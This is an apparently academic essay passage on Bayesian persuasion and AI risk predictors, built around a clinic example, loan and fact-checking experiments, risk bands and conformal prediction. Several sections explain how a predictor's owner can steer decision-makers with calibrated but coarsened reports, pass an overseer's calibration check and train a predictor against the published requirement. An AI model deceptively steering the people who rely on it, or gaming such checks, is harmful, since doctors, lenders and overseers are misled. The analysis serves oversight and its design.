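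Lin and Liu prove that every rule is credible in this sense when the sender's payoff does not depend on the unknown fact. A flat fee per treatment meets that condition. As long as 70 patients get "40%" and 30 get "10%", the predictor gains nothing by swapping patients between the groups, so the doctor could rely on the rule after counting how many patients got each message.

This would fail if low-risk patients brought a higher fee. The predictor could then replace the ten patients at 80% in the treated group with ten at 10%. The counts would stay the same, but only 21 of the 70 would be ill, and a doctor who foresaw the swap would stop treating. Comparing the messages with outcomes would expose the swap, and Jain and Perchet show that a calibration test repeated over time can replace commitment.

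*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) considers a sender with partial credibility, using a model by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin. In this model, a rule determines the message only some of the time, and the sender otherwise picks it freely. Suppose the clinic's rule holds for a random three-quarters of patients, and the predictor gives everyone else the message that leads to treatment. The 25 patients outside the rule include 7.75 who are ill. Among the other 75, the rule can assign the same message to everyone with a risk of 30% or more, which is 45 patients, 20.25 of them ill. In total, 28 of the 70 patients who get this message are ill, or 40%, so the doctor still treats all 70, even knowing about the tampering. If the rule held for less than 60% of patients, no message could convey a 40% risk, and treatments would fall to zero.

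Results on senders who choose which findings to disclose are mixed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds conditions under which the receiver ends up with the same beliefs as under full commitment, because the receiver allows for the sender's selective disclosure. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that in many settings the sender gets less than the full-commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure enough about the sender's type.

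Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender communicating with a rational receiver can't do better than it does with full commitment. So 70 is the maximum when the doctor understands how the predictor behaves, and weaker commitment can only lower it. This limit doesn't apply when the doctor is unsuspecting.

### If the doctor's prior or threshold is different

The model also assumes that the doctor knows the mix of patients. This assumption matters little when the message is a true number, because "40%" already gives the belief the doctor needs. It matters more for verbal labels and silence. A doctor who had come from a hospital with an average risk of 45%, and assumed the same average here, would treat all 100 patients if told nothing. The fee-earning predictor would then do best to stay silent, and the doctor would lose 9.

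According to Kamenica, Alonso and Câmara show in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* that when sender and receiver have different priors and the receiver's action depends only on the average of the receiver's belief, the sender can almost always gain by revealing something. This holds even if the receiver's mistake already favours the sender. The newly arrived doctor is an exception, because the predictor cannot get more than 100 treatments.

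Suppose the predictor doesn't know the doctor's threshold, which is equally likely to be 40% or 50%. Sending "40%" for 70 patients now leads to 70 treatments if the threshold is 40% and none if it is 50%, for an average of 35. The predictor does better by combining the patients at 80% and 50% with only 15 of those at 30%. This group of 45 has an average risk of 50%, so the doctor treats all of them at either threshold. No other rule gets more treatments on average. A doctor with the 40% threshold now keeps a gain of 4.5 out of a possible 6.

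That doctor would also have a reason to answer "50%" if the predictor asked for the threshold so that it could tailor its messages. Kolotilin, Li and colleagues analyse persuasion when the sender does not know the receiver's preferences. Kamenica reports that they found the sender gains nothing from being able to ask about those preferences.

### When steering gains nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow say that a sender "benefits from persuasion" if it does better than by revealing nothing. By that standard, the predictor that reports "31%" for everyone does not benefit, since the doctor would have treated nobody anyway. But it has prevented 30 treatments compared with reporting exact forecasts. Their conditions for persuasion to be useless therefore don't apply to steering, which is useless when the predictor can't do better than by reporting its exact forecasts.

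A predictor whose interests matched the doctor's could not gain by grouping cases. Its payoff would be the larger of 0 and p − 0.4, which is a convex function of the doctor's belief p, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal for any convex payoff.

Steering can gain the maker nothing even when its interests differ somewhat from the doctor's. Suppose the maker cares about the doctor's gain but also earns a fee worth f per treatment on the same scale. It then wants the doctor to treat every patient whose risk is above 0.4 − f. If f is below 0.1, those are the same 30 patients the doctor treats when given exact forecasts, so steering gains nothing. If f is between 0.1 and 0.3, the best result for the maker is 60 treatments, and if f is above 0.3, it is 70. In a clinic with many patients just under 40%, though, even a tiny fee would make steering worthwhile.

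How much a lobbyist does best to reveal can depend on how strongly its preferred policy responds to the facts, rather than on the size of its disagreement with the decision-maker. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician wants the policy that best fits the facts, ω. A lobbyist prefers αω + (1 − α)ω*, a mixture of that policy and an extreme target, ω*. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if α is above one half and nothing if it is below, however extreme the target is.

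## What a calibration check lets through

An overseer who distrusts the clinic's predictor could compare its past reports with what happened to the patients. If the predictor reported "40%" for 70 patients, about 28 of them should have been ill. The overseer can check this without access to the model or knowledge of how it picks its messages. The check exposes false numbers, but not the rule that gets 70 patients treated by reporting "40%" for them and "10%" for the other 30.

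### How a track record replaces commitment

Jain and Perchet study a calibration check as a repeated game between an expert and a decision-maker. Each day, the expert sends a probability for that day's event, and the decision-maker tests the expert's record. If the record passes, the decision-maker acts as if the forecast were correct. If it fails, the decision-maker takes a default action and the expert receives a penalty large enough that failing is never worthwhile.

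The test groups past days by forecast. Suppose there have been T days, the expert gave the forecast q on n(q) of them, and the event happened on a share y(q) of those. For a yes-or-no event, the expert passes if

Σ (n(q)/T) × |y(q) − q| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used and ε is a small allowance for chance. The left-hand side is the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. The clinic's overseer would need a generous allowance at first, because among 70 patients with an average risk of 40%, the share who are ill will often be 5 percentage points too high or too low. Among 7,000 such patients, the typical gap is about half a point.

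In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, the honest forecast of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others. An expert who reports 100% and 0% will fail a calibration check, because it rains on only 80% of the days forecast as certain rain. But an expert who reports 60% and 40% can pass. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the expert reports "60%" on two-thirds of the 80% days and one-third of the 20% days, and "40%" on the rest. It then rains on 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of the days with the higher forecast, and on 40% of the others. A person who cancels outdoor plans when the chance of rain is above 70% would cancel on half the days if given the honest forecasts, but never cancels if given the expert's.

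Another example has a financial platform that reports 15% and 85% when its honest forecasts are 5% and 95%. To make "15%" accurate, the platform draws 8/9 of the cases behind it from those at 5% and 1/9 from those at 95%:

8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%.

A predictor can replace forecasts of 5% and 95% with "15%" and "85%" and remain calibrated. It labels as "15%" a group with eight 5% cases for every 95% case, and reverses that ratio for "85%". The new figures are only ten points from the old ones, but the event is almost certain to happen in one of every nine cases labelled "15%".

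Both examples follow from a general result. In the long run, the forecasts that can pass the calibration check are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the honest ones. These are also the reports available to a sender who publicly commits to a reporting policy. Jain and Perchet conclude that the expert's best long-run payoff equals the persuasion value, the most a committed sender could get. The expert can get this payoff without announcing a policy, and the decision-maker doesn't have to know the policy or apply Bayes' rule.

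In the clinic, introducing the test could therefore increase steering. Without commitment or checks, a wary doctor ignores the predictor and treats nobody. Once the doctor can rely on the test, the predictor can get 70 patients treated. The doctor's gain is 0 in both cases.

A predictor can also pass the test without any information about individual patients, since forecasting "31%" for everyone would pass. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can pass in the long run without knowing even the overall rate, whatever the outcomes, by randomising its forecasts in response to its past errors. Jain and Perchet compare what informed and uninformed experts can attain, which shows how much an expert gains from information. In the clinic, an uninformed predictor gets no treatments, so the fine forecasts are worth 70 treatments to the predictor's maker.

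### How much a small tolerance adds

No real predictor is perfectly calibrated (*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, 2026), so any practical test has to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how a predictor's owner would use that tolerance. In their model, the owner may choose any predictor whose average calibration error stays within a set limit, and the decision-maker trusts every prediction.

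The owner can choose among perfectly calibrated predictors even with a budget of zero, and a positive budget also lets the owner distort the probabilities. Feng and Tang show that when the owner's payoff depends only on the decision-maker's action, the best predictor for the owner overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between. Researchers have found similar patterns in ordinary neural networks, so an overseer cannot infer a motive from such a pattern.

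In the clinic, the fee-earning predictor would use the allowed error to add more low-risk patients to the "40%" group. Each extra patient at 10% adds 0.3 to the group's total gap between reported and true risk. An allowed average error of one percentage point permits a total gap of 1 across 100 patients, so the predictor can add three more patients and raise the number of treatments to 73. If the allowed average error were nine points, the predictor could report "40%" for all 100. The doctor would then lose 9, which is worse than having no predictor.

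A stricter limit on calibration error isn't always better for the decision-maker. Feng and Tang construct a case in which the decision-maker does better when the predictor's owner is allowed some calibration error than when the predictor must be perfectly calibrated, because the allowance changes which predictor the owner prefers. They also warn that people may stop trusting the predictions if the allowance is too large.

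### Penalties that help the sender

An overseer could penalise miscalibration instead of setting a limit on it. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, analyse this for online platforms, where the penalty might be damage to the platform's reputation. They also checked the "hot home" label used by the property site Redfin, which defined it as a home with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018, only 53.1% had an accepted offer within that time.

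In their model, a platform wants a customer to buy a product. The customer sees the platform's forecast but not its algorithm. The platform incurs a penalty of λ times the average distance between its claims and the truth. If λ is zero, the customer never buys, for the same reason the wary doctor treats nobody.

Guo and Shmaya prove, for a common family of distance measures, that the platform's best equilibrium payoff rises with the penalty weight λ. In their example, 3/8 of products are worth buying. The customer buys with overall probability λ/2 when λ is at most 5/4, and 3/4 once λ reaches 2. The platform then earns as much as it could by publicly committing to a rule. A heavier penalty makes the platform's claims more believable, so it can sell more products that the customer would reject with full information.

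In the platform's best equilibrium, the customer gains nothing on average from the platform's forecasts, whatever the level of the penalty. This is because the message that leads to a purchase makes the customer indifferent between buying and not buying, just as "40%" makes the clinic's doctor indifferent about treatment.

Similarly, in the clinic, changing one more patient's report from "10%" to "40%" earns the predictor's maker one fee and adds 0.3 to the total gap. A penalty above 3⅓ fees per unit of gap therefore keeps the predictor to its rule of 70 treatments. A higher penalty changes nothing further, because the rule has no gap to penalise.

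Guo and Shmaya contrast their result with older models in which the sender must name a particular state and incurs a penalty for any departure from the actual one. In those models, the sender can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything it knows, so large penalties produce full disclosure. A calibration penalty is weaker because the sender can describe a group accurately without revealing anything about the differences within it.

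### Calibration that depends on the decision

Calibration requires every number to be right on average. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, use a looser standard that asks only whether the numbers are right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. Let Y be the outcome and f(X) the forecast made from a case's features X. The predictor is decision calibrated if, for every decision-maker and every action a,

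E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{a is the best action given f(X)}] = 0.

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so it selects the cases where the decision-maker takes action a.

Suppose the clinic's predictor reports "50%" for the ten patients at 80%, "65%" for the twenty at 50%, and exact figures for everyone else. The two false numbers would fail an ordinary calibration test, and they rank the higher-risk patients below the lower-risk ones. But the doctor treats all 30 of these patients, and their average reported risk and average true risk are both 60%. The predictor is therefore decision calibrated for this doctor. It is not decision calibrated for a doctor with a threshold of 60%, who would treat only the patients reported at "65%" of these 30 and find that half of them were healthy.

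Decision calibration protects people against swap regret, which is the most they could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. If the doctor would have done better by leaving untreated everyone who got treatment, the difference is swap regret. Tang and colleagues prove that if the error in the formula above is at most ε, the average swap regret is at most

2 × L × |A| × ε,

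where |A| is the number of available actions and L is the most that the payoff from any action can change per unit change in the outcome.

The proof compares payoffs calculated from the forecasts with payoffs calculated from actual outcomes. The chosen actions have the highest payoffs under the forecasts, so no swap could improve on them there. Using outcomes instead of forecasts changes the payoff of the chosen actions by at most L × |A| × ε, and that of the swapped actions by at most the same amount, so swap regret is at most 2 × L × |A| × ε. For the clinic's doctor, L is 1 and there are two actions, so an error of ε = 0.01 limits swap regret to 0.04 per patient, or 4 per 100 patients. With perfect decision calibration, the limit is zero.

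The theorem covers any number of decision-makers with different values, as long as the predictor is decision calibrated for each of them. Tang and colleagues also prove that none of them would have done better by acting on another member's values. Full calibration covers every decision-maker, because forecasts are calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them has swap regret.

### Training a predictor to serve its owner and pass

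A predictor's owner might have only past data and not know how risks are distributed across cases. Tang and colleagues show that past data is enough to train a predictor that serves the owner while leaving every decision-maker with almost no swap regret. They suggest public-spirited uses, such as a government agency whose climate forecasts guide farmers' choice of crops. But the method takes the owner's goal as an input, and that goal could equally be to earn a fee for each treatment.

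The algorithm, called PerDecCal, starts with a set of candidate predictors and plays a game between two parts of the training program:

1. The learner picks the candidate that gives the owner the highest payoff on the data, after subtracting penalties for calibration errors.
2. The auditor checks the errors for each action and each decision-maker, and raises the penalties on those above the tolerance.
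3. The two repeat these steps for many rounds.
4. The final predictor is an equal random mixture of all the candidates that the learner picked.

With enough data, it is very likely that the resulting predictor exceeds the permitted calibration error by at most a small margin and that the owner's payoff is within the same margin of the best possible. The data needed grows only slowly with the number of candidate predictors and does not depend on how many different cases could arise. With one decision-maker, the owner does about as well as a sender who knew the full distribution of cases and was limited to the same candidates.

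The owner controls the auditor in this algorithm. If an overseer publishes a calibration requirement, the owner can use it as a constraint in training, and the trained predictor will serve the owner as far as the requirement permits. In the clinic, if the candidates include the rule that produces the 70 treatments, training on fees would find that rule or another that earns about as much.

### A doctor who learns from experience

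The doctor might ignore the stated numbers and learn from results instead. A mean-based learner chooses, for each message, the action that has had the best average result so far after that message. Such a doctor can have no regret in the usual sense, meaning that no single action taken every time the message appeared would have done better. This standard is weaker than no swap regret, which compares each action taken with its alternatives separately.

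Jain and Perchet show that an expert can do at least as well against a decision-maker who minimises ordinary regret as against one who uses the calibration test. Against a mean-based learner, the expert can sometimes do better, and in their example earns an average of 28/11 (about 2.55) instead of 2.

With only two actions, a doctor with no ordinary regret also has no swap regret, because the comparisons with treating everyone and treating nobody cover both possible swaps. To see how the predictor can exploit a learner, suppose the clinic also has a stronger drug, worth 2p − 1 for a patient with risk p. The doctor prefers it to the ordinary treatment when the risk is at least 60%, and the predictor's maker earns two fees for it instead of one. If the doctor knows the predictor's rule, the maker can earn at most 75 fees, by reporting "60%" for 15 patients and "40%" for 45.

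The maker can earn more from a doctor who learns. The predictor labels the same 70 patients "high" as before and lists them from highest risk to lowest. (Each patient stands for a thousand similar ones, to keep chance out of the example.) The first 30 patients have risks of 80% and 50%, so the average among "high" patients seen so far stays at 60% or more and the doctor prescribes the stronger drug. The next 40 have risks of 30% and 10%, which pull the running average down from 60% to 40%. The doctor gives all of them the ordinary treatment because of the earlier patients' results. The maker earns 60 fees from the first 30 patients and 40 from the next 40, for a total of 100.

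The doctor gains 6 from the first 30 patients and loses 6 on the next 40, for a total of 0. No single action for all 70 would have done better, so the doctor has no ordinary regret. But leaving the last 40 untreated would have saved 6, which is the doctor's swap regret.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that learning without swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. As the decision-maker's average swap regret approaches zero, the most the sender can get approaches the persuasion value, even if the sender knows the learning method and changes strategy over time. This protection can fail when the decision-maker has private information, as bidders in an auction do. It may also fail for a doctor who has noticed something at the bedside that the predictor doesn't know.

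### What having no regret leaves out

The strongest protection against a learner's mistakes therefore brings the predictor back down to the persuasion value. In the original clinic, that means 70 treatments and a gain of 0 for the doctor. The table applies the tests to five possible reports. It assumes that the doctor uses the 40% threshold and trusts the numbers, and that there are enough patients for chance to average out.

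| What the predictor reports | Average calibration error | Swap regret per 100 patients | Treated | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecasts | 0 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| "40%" for 70 patients, "10%" for 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| "31%" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "40%" for 73 patients, "10%" for 27 | 0.9 points | 0.9 | 73 | −0.9 |
| "40%" for everyone | 9 points | 9 | 100 | −9 |

The first three reports pass every test in this section. They are calibrated, so they are also decision calibrated for every doctor, leave no swap regret and incur no miscalibration penalty. The tests detect the last two reports, and the swap regret equals what the doctor loses by trusting the false numbers.

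A doctor with no swap regret could not have made better use of the messages received. The doctor received only "40%" and "10%", and no other way of responding to them would have produced a gain above 0. Swap regret compares only different responses to the same messages, so it doesn't include the gain of 6 that the doctor would have made if the predictor had sent exact forecasts.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) raises a related problem for people who receive several calibrated forecasts. Comparing their results with the best choice in hindsight can understate what they could have achieved by combining the forecasts. These people have the extra information, but the clinic's doctor doesn't, because the predictor never reported which of the 70 patients were at 80% and which were at 10%.

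The same calibrated report can also hurt some doctors much more than others. If each treatment is worth the patient's risk minus the doctor's threshold, the colleague with a threshold of 20% would gain 15 from exact forecasts and still gains 14 from "40%" and "10%". A doctor with a threshold of 60% would gain 2 from exact forecasts by treating the ten patients at 80%, but treats nobody and gains nothing when given "40%" and "10%". This doctor loses out even though the predictor's maker designed the report for someone else.

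## Risk bands and the value judgement in a cut-off

A predictor that reports risk in two bands must choose where to put the cut between them. In the clinic, the doctor treats 60, 30 or 10 patients depending on the cut. The table compares the doctor, whose threshold is 40%, with the colleague whose threshold is 20%. Both know the cut and the average risk in each band. A treatment is worth the patient's risk minus the threshold of the person giving it, so the two gain columns use different scales.

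| Cut | Average risk below and above it | Doctor treats | Doctor's gain | Colleague treats | Colleague's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% and 45% | 60 | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| 50% | 19% and 60% | 30 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 80% | 26% and 80% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 11 |
| None (exact forecasts) | | 30 | 6 | 60 | 15 |

The doctor would lose nothing from a cut at their own threshold of 40%, because it separates the patients they should treat from the rest. The cut at 50% works equally well for this doctor, since no patient has a forecast between 40% and 50%. But it leaves the colleague worse off by 3, because the colleague can't tell the patients at 30% from those at 10%. The cut at 80% is useless to the colleague, who treats all 100 patients, as they would without a predictor.

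No single cut-off serves both doctors, but three bands with edges at 30% and 50% would. A third doctor with a threshold of 60% would need another edge at 80%. Each of the clinic's four kinds of patient would then have its own band, which amounts to reporting exact forecasts.

The threshold formula shows which values each cut suits. The 30% cut suits someone who thinks a missed case is between 2⅓ and 9 times as bad as a needless treatment. The 50% cut suits a ratio between 1 and 2⅓, and the 80% cut a ratio between ¼ and 1. The 50% cut therefore suits the doctor, whose ratio is 1.5, and the 30% cut suits the colleague, whose ratio is 4. Whoever sets the cut is choosing between these ratios, even if they picked 50% because it is a round number.

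### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about scientists. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s separated the discovery of a theory from its justification, hoping to reserve justification for reason and evidence alone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter there too. His argument is now called the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one:

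1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of doing science. The same argument applies to the clinic's predictor, with "put the patient in the upper band" in place of "accept the hypothesis".

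In his 1956 reply, Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. In the clinic, this means reporting exact forecasts so that the doctor and the colleague can each apply their own threshold.

Rudner's second argument against this kind of reply was that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 30% and not 25% or 35%. This is less convincing than his first argument, because a person can be 30% confident of rain without having accepted any further claim about their own confidence.

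Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics about his original argument but defends his conclusion by strengthening both lines of the argument. Advisers have to report on standard scales that are coarser than their beliefs, so they must sometimes choose between two imperfect reports. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% and the scale has only "30%" and "50%". The evidence favours neither, but the doctor will treat the patient after one report and not the other. To repair the second line, Steele distinguishes private from public decisions. A scientist may hold a belief without deciding anything, but must decide what to publish.

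One could object that an adviser who always rounds halves down by convention isn't making a value judgement. But the convention leads to fewer treatments, so the value judgement may belong to its author. If the author never considered the effect on treatment, nobody has steered the doctor, though the scale still suits some doctors better than others.

Finer scales also reduce the problem. Rounding to whole percentages can change the doctor's action only for patients within half a point of the threshold. Steele's argument that advisers cannot avoid coarse reports is weaker for software than for people. A human expert may have no belief more precise than "about a third", but the clinic's predictor computes a specific figure and can report it. If the predictor uses two bands, somebody chose them over a more exact report it could have given.

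Exact forecasts still involve value judgements. Before training the predictor, its developers had to decide, for example, whether it should predict any illness or only illness severe enough to need a hospital bed. A doctor who cares about one but receives a probability of the other cannot correct the mismatch by applying a different threshold.

### Bands already in use

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) gives several examples of software that reports bands. One dental product shows the risk of disease in three coloured bands, without the raw probabilities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages from lenders, provide software that sorts loan applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The lender still decides and carries the legal liability. But the category affects how easily the lender can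 resell the loan, so it changes what the lender stands to gain as well as what it knows.

Pretrial risk scores, which judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, can run from 1 to 6. If a court labels the top scores "high risk", the judge needs to know what share of released defendants with those scores miss court or are arrested again. Suppose the share is 30%. A judge who would detain people only above 50% should then release everyone labelled "high risk". Extending the label to lower scores would reduce the share further, but the judge would see the same label. Publishing the share would help the judge only if it were accurate, and the share Redfin claimed for its "hot homes" was not.

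### Loan specialists and three cuts

Pooling cannot help a doctor who updates correctly, but it might help people who misuse exact numbers. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist approved or rejected 50 applicants based on simplified versions of real loan applications.

The specialists made ten decisions without AI help and ten with a model's raw score, from 0 to 100, for the chance of repayment on time. For the other thirty, they saw only a yes/no message on whether the score was above a cut-off, which was 30, 50 or 70 for ten decisions each. The five conditions came in random order. The researchers told the specialists each cut-off and how well the model performed.

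Specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a loan that the applicant repaid or denied one that the applicant did not repay. Both errors therefore cost them the same amount, so the action threshold was 50%. The specialists had no information about the applicant that the model lacked, so their best strategy was to approve whenever the score was above 50.

| Help given | Correct decisions |
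|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Raw score | 70% |
| Yes/no, cut at 30 | 69% |
| Yes/no, cut at 50 | 74% |
| Yes/no, cut at 70 | 67% |
| *Approving everyone* | 66% |
| *Following the model exactly* | 82% |

Specialists did 4 percentage points better with the cut at 50 than with the raw score, and 6 points better than with no help. The other two cuts did not improve on no help, and the raw score's small advantage over no help was not statistically significant. Specialists were also about 7% faster with the cut at 50 than with the raw score.

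The improvement came from pooling different scores into one message. Specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, so a score of 51 was often too weak to change the mind of someone inclined to refuse. The message "above 50" covers every score from 51 to 100, which makes it more persuasive than 51 and still persuasive enough for an applicant who scored 100. The gain over showing the raw score was largest for applicants with scores from 34 to 66, for whom accuracy rose from 58% to 66%.

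As the cut rose from 30 to 70, the specialists approved more applicants after a "yes" and also more after a "no". This is sensible, because applicants on either side of a higher cut have higher scores on average. But even though the specialists knew where the cut was and responded to it in the right direction, accuracy differed by 7 points between the best and worst cuts.

The advantage over the raw score is less certain than it looks from the headline figure. Among specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, who made up about 65% of the sample, the advantage was still 4 points but only weakly significant. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced it to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

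The bonus also settled the value judgement in advance. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should lend only when the probability of repayment is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The cut-off at 50 would encourage that lender to make many loans it should refuse.

When the specialists chose their own help at the end, 69 asked for the raw score, 45 for a yes/no message with a cut-off they set themselves, and 35 for no AI. Those cut-offs tended to be above 50, which Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest reflects training that emphasises picking out clearly good applicants. Setting the cut-off that high was a mistake under the experiment's bonus, but it could be good judgement at a bank where defaults are expensive.

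### Fact-checkers who did better with exact figures

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from bands. Their online participants classified statements as true or false with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability x that the statement is true.

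The shape of V shows whether pooling helps. Suppose equal numbers of statements have probabilities x₁ and x₂. If V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, then

V((x₁ + x₂)/2) ≤ (V(x₁) + V(x₂))/2.

The left-hand side is people's accuracy when they see only the average, and the right-hand side is their accuracy when they see each exact figure. Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from participants' decisions and found that it was convex, so showing the exact figure was best for every statement that went to a person.

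If the model gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, software that answers "true" will be right 95% of the time. People who saw such confident predictions did worse, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy therefore automated the confident cases and gave people the rest along with the exact prediction. Withholding the prediction in the remaining cases made almost no difference.

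When people had to make every decision, exact figures again performed best, but their advantage over a "stoplight" version with only three possible messages was not statistically significant. Well-placed bands therefore performed nearly as well even here. In a second experiment, V predicted the accuracy of all five policies tested to within 1.6 percentage points.

In both experiments, people gave the AI too little weight, but only the fact-checkers added useful knowledge. The loan specialists had no information that the model lacked, so almost anything that made them follow it more closely improved their decisions, and automation would have done better still. For the fact-checkers, the best mixed policy clearly beat full automation, and pushing them harder towards the model's answer could have overridden what they knew. A doctor who examines patients may be more like the fact-checkers.

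The messages also differed. The loan specialists learned only which side of the cut a score was on, while the fact-checkers always received a probability, so when cases were pooled, they saw the group's average probability. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends on this number and not on the rule that produced it. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that a related assumption fails when the person's information overlaps with the AI's, as it did in their experiment. One group of participants were experienced professionals, and the other had no special training. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

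Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. But their measure of accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. This hardly matters for a statement at 95%, because few people have a threshold above that, but it matters a great deal at 60%, where automating the decision would apply one threshold to everyone.

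### Correcting readers and exploiting them

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) analyses a benevolent sender who coarsens information into categories for a reader with biased beliefs. Coarsening can completely correct the reader's mistakes only if the categories are both safe (they lead the reader to the best action despite the bias) and lossless (they keep all the value the information would have for an ideal reader).

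The clinic's "low" and "high" labels, divided at 50%, meet both conditions for the rushed doctor, who endorses a threshold of 40% but treats everyone above 25%. The labels fail for a hastier doctor who endorses the same threshold but treats everyone at 15% or above. Patients labelled "low" have an average risk of 19%, so this doctor would treat all 100 patients and lose 9, compared with a gain of 3 from exact forecasts.

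The predictor could make a gentler correction by putting 13 of the patients at 30% in a group with all forty at 10%. Their average risk would be 14.9%, just low enough for the hasty doctor to leave them untreated, and the gain would rise to 4.3. No grouping could raise the gain to 6 with this doctor, because there aren't enough patients at 10% to offset the other 17 at 30%. Braghieri proves more generally that biased updating is hardest to correct in decisions where information would be most valuable to an unbiased reader.

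To find such a grouping, the designer needs to know how the reader will respond to each message. A designer with other aims can use the same knowledge. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that their theoretical results still hold if the designer and the reader want different things, although the designer would then have to allow for the reader responding strategically.

They also used past decisions to predict how accurate each specialist would be with each cut. According to their model, about 45% of specialists would do better with a cut at 30 or 70 than with the cut at 50, and assigning each person their best cut would raise average accuracy by 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) planned to set the cuts this way in a registered follow-up, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. The predictions could also identify the cut that makes each specialist approve the most loans. Without making any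 "yes" or "no" false, a lender's sales department could use that cut to get approval for loans that the specialists would have refused on the raw score.

The clinic's overseer has the same problem with a predictor that uses a cut at 30%. A maker who wants the fees would choose this cut, but so might a well-meaning one who believes doctors underestimate how bad a missed case is. The overseer can't tell from the format which maker chose it, but can still learn that the cut is in the wrong place for this doctor by asking which threshold the doctor endorses.

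## Prediction sets and intervals of different widths

When a patient could have any of several conditions, the clinic's predictor can report a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that should contain the true one with a stated frequency. Choosing that frequency is a value judgement, like choosing the cutoff between two risk bands, and whoever makes the choice can use it to steer the decision-maker.

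Suppose a patient has a lump. The predictor assigns an 86% probability to a benign condition, 8% to an infection and 6% to cancer. It can build a prediction set by adding diagnoses, most likely first, until their total probability reaches the stated level.

| Stated level | Diagnoses listed | Chance that the list contains the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Benign | 86% |
| 90% | Benign, infection | 94% |
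| 95% | Benign, infection, cancer | 100% |

### How conformal prediction builds a set

The table assumes that the model's probabilities are right. Hullman and colleagues point out that many neural networks produce figures that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Conformal prediction deals with this by checking the model against cases it did not train on. The common version, split conformal prediction, builds a 90% set in four steps:

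1. Set aside some cases with known diagnoses, say 99 earlier patients.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model did badly. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold. With n cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the rank to use is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, score each possible diagnosis as if it were the true one, and list those at or below the threshold.

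For simplicity, suppose all 99 earlier patients had the same forecast as the new one, and that 85 had a benign condition (score 0.14), eight an infection (0.92) and six cancer (0.94). The 90th lowest score is 0.92, so the set includes the benign condition and the infection but not cancer. The 85th lowest score, 0.14, and the 95th lowest, 0.94, give the other two sets in the table.

The guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new patient is like the earlier ones, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce longer lists. It no longer holds if the clinic starts to receive a different kind of patient.

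When the prediction is a quantity, the same steps give an interval. If the score is the model's error in days and the 90th lowest score is three, a predicted hospital stay of five days becomes "two to eight days". This interval is for one patient's stay, and an interval for the average stay would be much narrower.

The 90% coverage is an average over patients. No method can guarantee it for every individual without further assumptions about the data, and Hullman and colleagues cite papers that wrongly describe these sets as "personalized". Because a set doesn't rank its members, very different forecasts can produce the same set. A patient with a 48% chance of a benign condition and a 46% chance of infection would get the same 90% set as a patient for whom those chances are 86% and 8%.

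### What a cautious doctor does with each set

Suppose the doctor weighs the possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are worse.

| Action | Loss if benign | Loss if infection | Loss if cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Prescribe antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Order a biopsy | 6 | 6 | 6 |

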